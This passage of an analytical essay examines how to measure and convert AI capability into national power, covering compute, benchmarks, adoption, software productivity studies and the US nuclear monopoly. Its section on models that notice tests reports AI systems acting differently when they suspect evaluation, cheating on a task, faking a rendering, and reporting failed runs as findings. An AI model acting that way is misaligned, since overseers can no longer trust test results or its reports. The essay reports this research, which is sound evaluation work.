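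Computing power, or compute, is the most popular proxy because chips are physical objects that people manufacture, sell and install. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent.

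Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) suggests a wider gap. It estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The two ratios do not conflict, because comparing the biggest sites helps to show who can concentrate the most computing in one place, while national shares show each country's total. A country with many medium-sized sites would do better on national share.

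Electricity is easier to observe than chips, but it would overstate Horinger's computing capacity. Epoch notes that China has plenty of energy and that Huawei's best chips do less computing per unit of electricity than Nvidia's. Two sites with the same power supply can therefore have very different computing output.

Measuring compute also leaves out how efficiently a model uses it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that OpenAI ran the comparison with Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, and that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. Cost also depends on pricing as well as the computing used. Even if the true difference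 in efficiency is much smaller than twentyfold, it could still exceed the fivefold gap in chips between the United States and China.

Some analysts compare countries by counting the models each has built. Segal reports that the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. The count shows who can build models, but a country that has built three good models may use them more than a country that has built 15.

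### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each one soon becomes too easy, which makes it hard to compare models over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch finds the values that best fit all available results. So a model that gets 30 per cent on a very hard test can rank above one that gets 90 per cent on an easy test, even if nobody ran both models on both tests.

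Suppose a = 0.1 and D = 160. A model with a capability of 164 would score 60 per cent, and one with 174 would score 80. On an easier benchmark with D = 130, the same models would score 97 and 99 per cent, and the test would hardly distinguish them. These values of a and D are illustrative, but Epoch did give Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in November 2026. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning round numbers to two older models, so it has no natural zero, and it makes no sense to say that a score of 174 is 16 per cent better than one of 150.

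The index also reduces a model's strengths to one number. Lee breaks the score down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. A government would have had reason to choose one model for writing secure code and another for developing new cryptography.

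Whoever chooses a benchmark's tasks has a lot of influence over its ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and materials science, although they judged it poor at software engineering. They left out government and real estate because they wanted to cover the fields where frontier models matter most. That is sensible for tracking the frontier, but a forecast of national power can hardly leave out government.

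### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to practical use. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design, each also completed by a paid professional. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the judges find the AI's work at least as good.

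When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent, or 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's table listed both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent.

Better models explain only part of this rise, because the July results also used stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours of computing per project, and a second AI that criticises each draft like a demanding client. Forecasters therefore have reason to expect more from existing models, since a state can improve the tools around a model without training a new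 one.

Human judges are expensive, but automated ones miss too much. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. The index still leaves out much of what states do. It covers self-contained projects that one person can deliver through a computer, with a clear brief and an existing example of success, and an air force's campaign planning meets none of these conditions.

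### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI also tried the models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results with the rubrics it would apply to a human (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

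The mistakes were often in judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

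A gap of 17 points may matter more than it seems. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and the work must satisfy all of them. A model that meets each item with probability 0.65, independently of the others, completes the whole task about 1 per cent of the time. At 0.82, it does so about 14 per cent of the time. Real rubric items are not independent, and some are much harder than others, so these figures only illustrate how a modest difference in average quality can become a large difference in finished work. A model's average can also rise slowly for a year with little practical effect, and then the model can become usable for many tasks at about the same time.

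Epoch removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks as models master them, the average will understate progress. The test is also small and covers a single research organisation. Still, it is good evidence that two models with the same index score can differ considerably in a particular workplace, and the same could be true in a ministry or an army.

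### Who is using AI

Adoption data measure whether people actually use AI models, which no test can measure. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues estimated that roughly one in ten people worldwide were using large AI models. In such an estimate, a teenager asking for a recipe counts the same as an engineer designing a missile.

Figures from inside the laboratories are more informative. According to Inc. Russia's report on the AISI letter, Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. By September, running those agents at OpenAI's public prices would have cost roughly twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

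These numbers describe two of the most enthusiastic users of AI anywhere, and they rest largely on the companies' own assessments. They also measure how much work agents do, which can rise much faster than useful results. A country whose firms use foreign models heavily would score well on national adoption figures, though it might lose access to those models in a dispute. Segal reports that middle powers hope spreading AI through their economies will count for at least as much as inventing it, a hope that depends on their suppliers' continued goodwill.

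### Models that notice the test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving roughly as it does in use. That assumption has become doubtful, particularly for alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

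Noticing a test would not matter if it left behaviour unchanged. Let r₁ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it suspects a test, and r₀ the rate when it does not. If it has the suspicion in a share s of test runs and a share u of real uses, then

rate in tests − rate in use = (s − u)(r₁ − r₀)

AISI's finding gives s = 0.96, meaning that the model is suspicious in 96 per cent of tests. We assume that it is suspicious in 10 per cent of real uses, so u = 0.1. If it misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when suspicious and 10 per cent otherwise, it will misbehave in 1.4 per cent of tests and 9.1 per cent of real uses. If the two rates are swapped, it will misbehave in 9.6 per cent of tests and 1.9 per cent of real uses. The tester sees only the rate in tests and cannot tell which case applies. Looking only at the tests in which the model was not suspicious would help little, because there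 are just 40 of them in every thousand.

There is evidence of errors in both directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

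Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse at OpenAI. They measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

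A model's guess about the aim of the test seems to explain much of this. When its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found experimentally that telling the agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong aim substantially raised or lowered its success rate. The formula above is therefore too simple, because r₁ is an average over several guesses.

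Tests remain useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. But the rate itself has become unreliable, and a general needs that figure before letting agents into a command network. A correction developed on one model may also fail on the next, as the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found test awareness shaping a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and complains that the company gave little indication of how much it changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

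### Measures made for AI

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures for comparing states. One, National Inference Compute, is the rate at which a country can sustain AI model output of a given quality, counted in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. It improves on counting chips because it includes how efficiently the models run and how much of the time the chips are working. However, the comparison can depend heavily on the quality standard chosen. If only one country has a model above the standard, its rival scores zero no matter how many chips the rival owns. Under a slightly lower standard, the two countries may score the same.

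Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing capacity for a national purpose and that capacity becoming available. A country whose huge data centres are busy serving private customers could have little capacity to use in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a rival with less computing, but closer links between its data centres and its armed forces, might be better off. This latency, like an army's readiness, is hard to know without a trial. A law that lets a government take over data centres doesn't show how quickly their engineers could switch them to military work.

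Clancy and Naugle model the whole system. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. The model's basic unit is the cabinet, a rack of equipment in a data centre. A standard cabinet holds 32 Nvidia H100 chips and performs 128 petaFLOPS, or 128 quadrillion calculations a second. They measure national power in zettaFLOPS. One zettaFLOPS is a million petaFLOPS and takes about 7,800 cabinets holding 250,000 chips. They also count a country's frontier models in the latest generation, the last three generations, and all generations.

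Sovereignty is the share of the computing available to a country that it controls itself, from 0 to 1. A country with two zettaFLOPS of its own and three from abroad has a sovereignty of 0.4. If its foreign suppliers cut it off, its sovereignty rises to 1 but its total computing falls by 60 per cent, so neither measure is very useful without the other.

The model is most useful for its account of what limits growth. More chips need more electricity, water and skilled staff. A shortage prompts investment, but building power stations and training engineers takes time, and growth stalls if they come too late. A country can therefore have more chips than it can power. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, though foreign resources can prolong it and an adversary can cut it short by attacking the scarcest input.

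The paper describes its measures as notional, and its model is a causal diagram that does not yet produce numbers. The model assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power and measures that power largely by compute, so it cannot test whether compute brings power. It may still help explain who will have the most compute.

### Ten times a rival's compute

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times its adversary's AI computing could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. Suppose country A has ten million AI chips and country B has one million of the same kind. This ratio implies only that, if both run the same model equally well, A can run ten times as many copies or let each copy reason for much longer.

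Even this advantage may be smaller than it looks. If B's engineers have a model that does the same work with a third of the computing power, A's output is only 3.3 times B's. A's lead could disappear in an emergency if its companies have committed nearly all their chips to customers and its government can free only 5 per cent within a month, while B's government can take half. Each government would then have 500,000 chips for national purposes.

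The lead also has a length in time. If B's capacity grows by a factor g each year, it will reach A's present level in

t = ln 10 / ln g

years. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide was growing 2.5-fold a year. If B's total capacity grew at that rate, it would be two and a half years behind. A would have moved on by then, but anything that needed only today's amount of computing would be within B's reach. A lead of this length is decisive only if A can use it to do something that B cannot later undo or copy.

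A could instead use its computing to train a better model. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the error by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. Small reductions in error have come with large gains in ability, but the formula does not predict which abilities will appear or when.

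Similarly, ten times as many AI researchers will not make ten times as many scientific discoveries if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same laboratory. If the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power λ, then A's tenfold lead in compute makes its research ten times as fast when λ = 1, about three times as fast when λ = 0.5, and only twice as fast when λ = 0.3. Nobody has measured λ for frontier AI across the sciences that matter to armed forces.

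Everything so far assumes that gains come smoothly. Pruet and colleagues contrast this with a case in which capability jumps once computing passes some threshold, and they give military planning as a possible example. A plan can contain a trap, a move that looks attractive until one thinks far enough ahead. Suppose each step offers ten options and a planner checks every combination. Looking one step further then takes ten times the computing, so A's entire lead buys a single extra step. If the trap becomes visible six steps ahead and B can see only five, A can set it and B will walk into it. If B can already see six, the extra step does nothing against that trap. (Good planners skip most of the options, so a real lead would buy more than one step.)

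Whether the gains come gradually or at a threshold also affects what B will want to do about them, even at the same ten-to-one ratio. Pruet and colleagues reason that if benefits arrive gradually, B loses more by attacking A's AI programme than by living with it. If A is about to cross a threshold that would give it a decisive advantage, B has a stronger reason to strike first.

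## From what a model can do to what a state or firm can use

By early 2026 the United States had more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. Pruet and colleagues estimated that these chips, running the best reasoning models of the time, could produce in a day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet output on this scale had not changed the foundations of national power. They thought that either the models weren't capable enough or nobody had found the right way to use them.

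Conversion means the steps by which an AI capability becomes wealth, military strength or influence. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides this path into four stages: a capability, a product, early adoption, and adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the technology. In his example, language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps.

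Any of these stages can go wrong. A tax office might, for example, try to catch fraud with a model that recognises false invoices. In tests, the model catches 90 per cent of fraudulent returns and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. That capability is impressive, but it makes a poor product when fraud is rare. If one return in a hundred is fraudulent, the model will correctly flag 9,000 returns out of a million and wrongly flag 49,500, so inspectors who follow up these flags will find no fraud in about 85 per cent of cases.

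A better version might fix that, but the office would still have to get its inspectors to use the model, which would require training, access to confidential files and a rule about who takes the blame for a mistake. Even then revenue might hardly change, because the inspectors could find ten times as many frauds but the lawyers could take no more of them to court than before. To collect the money, the office would have to settle most cases by letter, hire more lawyers or persuade parliament to change the procedure.

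### Electric motors in the factory

Factory owners took about forty years to go through the same steps with electricity, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920, and productivity surged in the decade after that.

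In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them a little money. The big gain came later, when each machine got its own small motor. Machines could then be arranged in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, one could be stopped without stopping the rest, and the building could be lighter and all on one floor. But this usually required a new building, and owners whose old buildings were still usable had good reason to wait. David calculated that the growth in motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

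Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may now be at the stage factories were at when they had one big motor in the engine room. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a firm can start using a language model the same day, without rebuilding its premises. Waiting for old equipment to wear out should therefore delay the adoption of AI much less than it delayed that of motors, though people may need just as long to work out what to do with AI.

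### Inventing a technology and spreading it

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy and leads to complementary inventions. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states gain most from such technologies by spreading them widely, whoever invented them. He disputes an older view that a state rises by dominating a few new industries early and profiting while its lead lasts.

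Ding compares the two views on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the science-based chemical industry, but the United States became the most productive economy, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A century later Japan led in important parts of electronics but did not overtake the United States as many people had expected, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. In each case he gives much of the credit to schools and standards that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers able to apply the new technology.

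For AI, the theory predicts that a lead of some months in the best model will matter little by itself, and that the gains will come late and across many industries. Several American commentators made similar arguments in 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby argued that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* concludes that China is probably winning by that measure, citing the country's 54 per cent share of the world's industrial robot installations and more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models.

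Those are poor measures of what Ding has in mind. A download doesn't show that anybody reorganised a business, and most industrial robots have little to do with frontier AI. Ding's 2023 research found that China ranked far lower at spreading new technologies through its economy than at producing them. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions, but warns that the contrast hides more basic questions about how well either can spread AI through its economy.

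Ding's theory also rests on technologies that a buyer could keep. An inventor could not switch off a steam engine that a mill owner had bought, but the maker of a frontier model can withdraw it from a foreign customer overnight, or never sell it at all. Other countries may therefore not get the chance to spread the technology through their economies faster than the inventor's country does. Open-weight models weaken this objection as long as they stay only some months behind the frontier. Deployment can also feed back into better AI, as in RAND's model of two competing economies.

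### Money, upheaval and the officials in between

In Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), whether an armed force adopts a major innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how far the organisation has to change to use it. Commercial demand makes an innovation cheaper. Organisations find it harder to change if they are old, define their main task narrowly and spend little on experiments. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but it was the American and Japanese navies that learned to use them as their main striking force. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, yet the Provisional IRA, with its long-established ways of fighting, never adopted it.

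An innovation that is expensive but easy to absorb should therefore strengthen states that are already rich, while a cheap but disruptive one gives newcomers an opportunity. AI has features of both. Training a frontier model costs billions, but commercial demand pays for most of that, and an army can rent or download a model for far less. Most armed forces will therefore probably find it harder to reorganize around AI than to pay for it, and some small, young ones may gain more than large, established ones. This prediction fails if the most valuable uses need enormous amounts of inference compute, because richer states would then have the advantage.

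The senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed mostly talked about upheaval, and many said the decisive factor was adoption, or whether armed forces and institutions can fit AI into their doctrine, operations and decisions. One said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Officials had heard plenty about AI but had not used it enough to believe it. Several interviewees wanted places where commanders could experiment safely. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between people who say AI will end the human race and people who say it can't add four-digit numbers. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was most alarmed by the possibility of a country that goes quiet, integrates AI properly and uses it to put fusion power on the grid or build a $500 electric car.

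These people have tried to change large organisations, so they know how hard it is. They are less reliable on whether that difficulty is the main obstacle, since anyone who has spent years fighting a bureaucracy will tend to see bureaucracy as the problem. OpenAI also sells the product that officials are supposedly slow to adopt.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a similar case about whole societies in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades because invention, innovation and diffusion each have their own speed limit. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, illustrates the stages with legal research: building the next language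 model is invention, using it to make a better research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because doctors and regulators want evidence that takes time to collect.

The essay also argues that power matters directly and intelligence at most indirectly. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but their knowledge, tools and institutions let them change the planet's climate. A very intelligent AI system would likewise have only the power that its tools and permissions gave it, and people can limit those even as its capabilities grow.

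They also doubt that more intelligence helps much with some of the tasks that matter most to states. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By February 2026, according to Pruet and colleagues, AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts, so the prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly.

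The argument from history shows that brains achieve little without tools, but not that a much more capable mind would be slow to make them. Our ancestors needed thousands of years partly because each generation had to relearn everything, while an AI system can copy what it knows in minutes.

Narayanan (2026) attached a condition to the thesis in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He also explained why he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and which many people consider the most likely cause of a discontinuity. The condition is a large concession, because people who expect a small lead to be decisive usually expect such a discontinuity.

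It is hard to say what would refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) complained that people were accepting the thesis simply because GPT-5 had disappointed them, when a single product reveals little about the long run. By the same reasoning, a single impressive model can't refute it. A fairer test is whether the delay between models gaining a capability and people benefiting from it shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

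### If AI does the adopting

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that has no bearing on whether it is true. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a better objection. People moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, but they may have nothing left to move to if machines take over mental work too. Part of that mental work has always been working out how to use the machines. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but a capable enough AI system might do the redesign needed for its own use.

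Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described in *Situational Awareness* (2024) how adoption could be slow for years and then come all at once when the models are good enough. Fitting early models into a business takes a lot of tedious work, so firms put it off. A later system could join a firm as a remote employee does, with an account, a manager and documents to read, and firms already know how to take on new staff.

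Somebody would still have to give the new employee access to the files, decide how far to trust it and answer for its mistakes. A firm with ten thousand such employees would also have to decide whether to check their work. The Remote Labor Index provides little evidence about these problems because its projects are self-contained. Better evidence comes from organisations that have already let AI do a large share of the work.

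### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. The company paid for AI tools without limit, so conditions were close to ideal.

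*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the developers started using AI in different months, the researchers could compare each person's output before and after starting, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company hit its target in the tenth month. The email made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times its old level after three months and twice that level after nine. How much of this gain AI caused is less certain. The basic method gives an average effect of adoption of 42 per cent, but two methods that compare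 adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these two estimates understate an effect that grows with use.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The study did not measure the value of the extra code.

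Human review did not keep pace with the extra code. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Code written with AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that sudden failures did not become more common but does not rule out an increase in defects that take a year to appear.

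The gain also depended on the age of the code, even though everyone had the same tools. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Horowitz's theory would predict something like this, though the newer projects also used more modern programming languages.

### From code written to software used

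Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens after review. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because so many people in the same year were quietly using AI already. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that go away and do a task alone. These are the estimated effects of using all three:

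| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, while releases, the versions that other people can install, rose by 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although most of the four had more new apps. Either the extra apps are bad or people need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish the two.

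Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with the idea of weak links. Each stage combines what comes from the stage before with further human effort, and neither can do much to replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for left and right shoes. Here the estimate is 0.25. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, this means

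output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work coming from the stage before and H is the human effort at this one, and both start at 1. Double A and output rises by 21 per cent. Multiply A by ten and it rises by 26 per cent, and it never gets past 26 per cent however large A becomes. But if something also doubles what people can do at this stage, then with A at ten, output jumps to about 2.5 times its original level. (The equal weights are only for illustration.) This is close kin to the formula for the undersea sensors, in which faster research hardly helped once building and testing took up most of the time.

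Whether the gap is permanent therefore depends on whether AI becomes part of H, as is already happening in software. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 per cent, and the agents that followed raised them by another 20. The company in He and colleagues' study handed most of its reviewing to AI within months of running short of reviewers. Both studies end in the first half of 2026, so neither covers the models released that autumn.

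That company could automate its reviews because a bad change to its software is usually easy to undo. A bank or a navy can tolerate fewer bad changes, so it would have to trust an automated reviewer far more before it stopped using a human one. Other stages are outside the organisation's control. A software firm can't give its customers more time to use its products, and a tax office can't pass legislation. So the gap looks temporary where errors are easy to undo and one organisation controls every stage, but much longer-lasting where the next step needs a physical trial or someone else's consent. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so most other work is probably further behind.

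### What AGI would do for Washington or Beijing

CNAS wants to bring some realism to a debate that "often veers into the fantastical", and it expects limits on each of its five mechanisms. Those limits may arise at the steps needed to turn a model's capabilities into something a state or firm can use.

Economic growth is the mechanism closest to the software studies, and it has similar bottlenecks. Power stations and planning permission limit growth as code review limits software output. Cost, which CNAS also stresses, is another limit. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one of the main AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even $856 a month is cheap relative to an engineer's salary, but it would not be relative to a clerk's in a poor country.

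A country could gain influence over information if people abroad adopted its models and came to rely on them for news, schooling and advice, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. CNAS advises Washington to offer AGI that is compatible with democracy and to avoid needless constraints on other countries' choices. That advice makes sense only if those countries will have a choice. Militaries have to procure new capabilities and train people on them before they can use them.

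Slow adoption offers some protection against misalignment or loss of control, because an AI system can do little damage if nobody uses it but a great deal once a government has reorganised itself around it. Slow adoption also helps with the political effects. If AGI puts many people out of work, a government can respond better with ten years to do it than with two. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the shock before it weakens society at home.

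CNAS divides the road to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. Slow conversion would blur them further, because the country that has AGI first need not be the first to benefit. If the leader gets there L months ahead and needs c₁ months to convert it, while its rival needs c₂, the leader has a usable advantage for

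L + c₂ − c₁

months. With a six-month lead, a leader that takes 36 months and a rival that takes 24, the answer is minus six, and the rival benefits first. This is Ding's theory in miniature. It is also a live possibility, since CNAS finds that AGI, though rising among Beijing's priorities, does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and a country that has spent those years putting ordinary AI to work may convert AGI faster. If AI does the adopting, however, the conversion times might shrink to three months and two. The leader would then have five months in which it could do things its rival could not, and almost everything would depend on what a state can do in five months.

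## Whether an AI lead could give one state military dominance

A state that alone could use a new generation of AI for five months would have a temporary monopoly, but military dominance requires much more. The most extreme form of dominance is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014) as enough for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds duration to the definition, so that the holder must be able to get the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

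Ordinary superiority is an advantage over a particular opponent. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with 100 hours of ground fighting, but the United States could not have done the same to Soviet troops in Poland without risking nuclear war. Even a state that alone has a revolutionary weapon can fall well short of dominance, as the United States did in the 1940s when no other country had nuclear weapons.

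### Four years alone with the bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had a monopoly on the weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, though historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

During its atomic monopoly, the United States obtained little from the Soviet Union that it could clearly credit to the bomb. Stalin kept his army in Eastern Europe and helped communists take full control of Poland and Czechoslovakia. Soviet diplomats rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. In 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain, but these were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift supplied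 the city with food and coal until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly may have discouraged an invasion of Western Europe, but this is hard to test because there is no good evidence that Stalin planned one.

The American atomic arsenal was small, with 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

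Those who expect an AI lead to be decisive can fairly reply that an AI leader with automated factories would not be short of weapons, as the United States was during its nuclear monopoly. That monopoly is better evidence about whether a leader would be willing to use its advantage to coerce rivals. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, but President Truman's government never did. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, and doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would win everyday disputes today.

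The United States and Britain learned that the American nuclear monopoly had ended when their weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that there is unlikely to be a comparable way to detect a rival's progress in AI. A state could therefore keep acting as if it were alone at the frontier after a rival had caught up.

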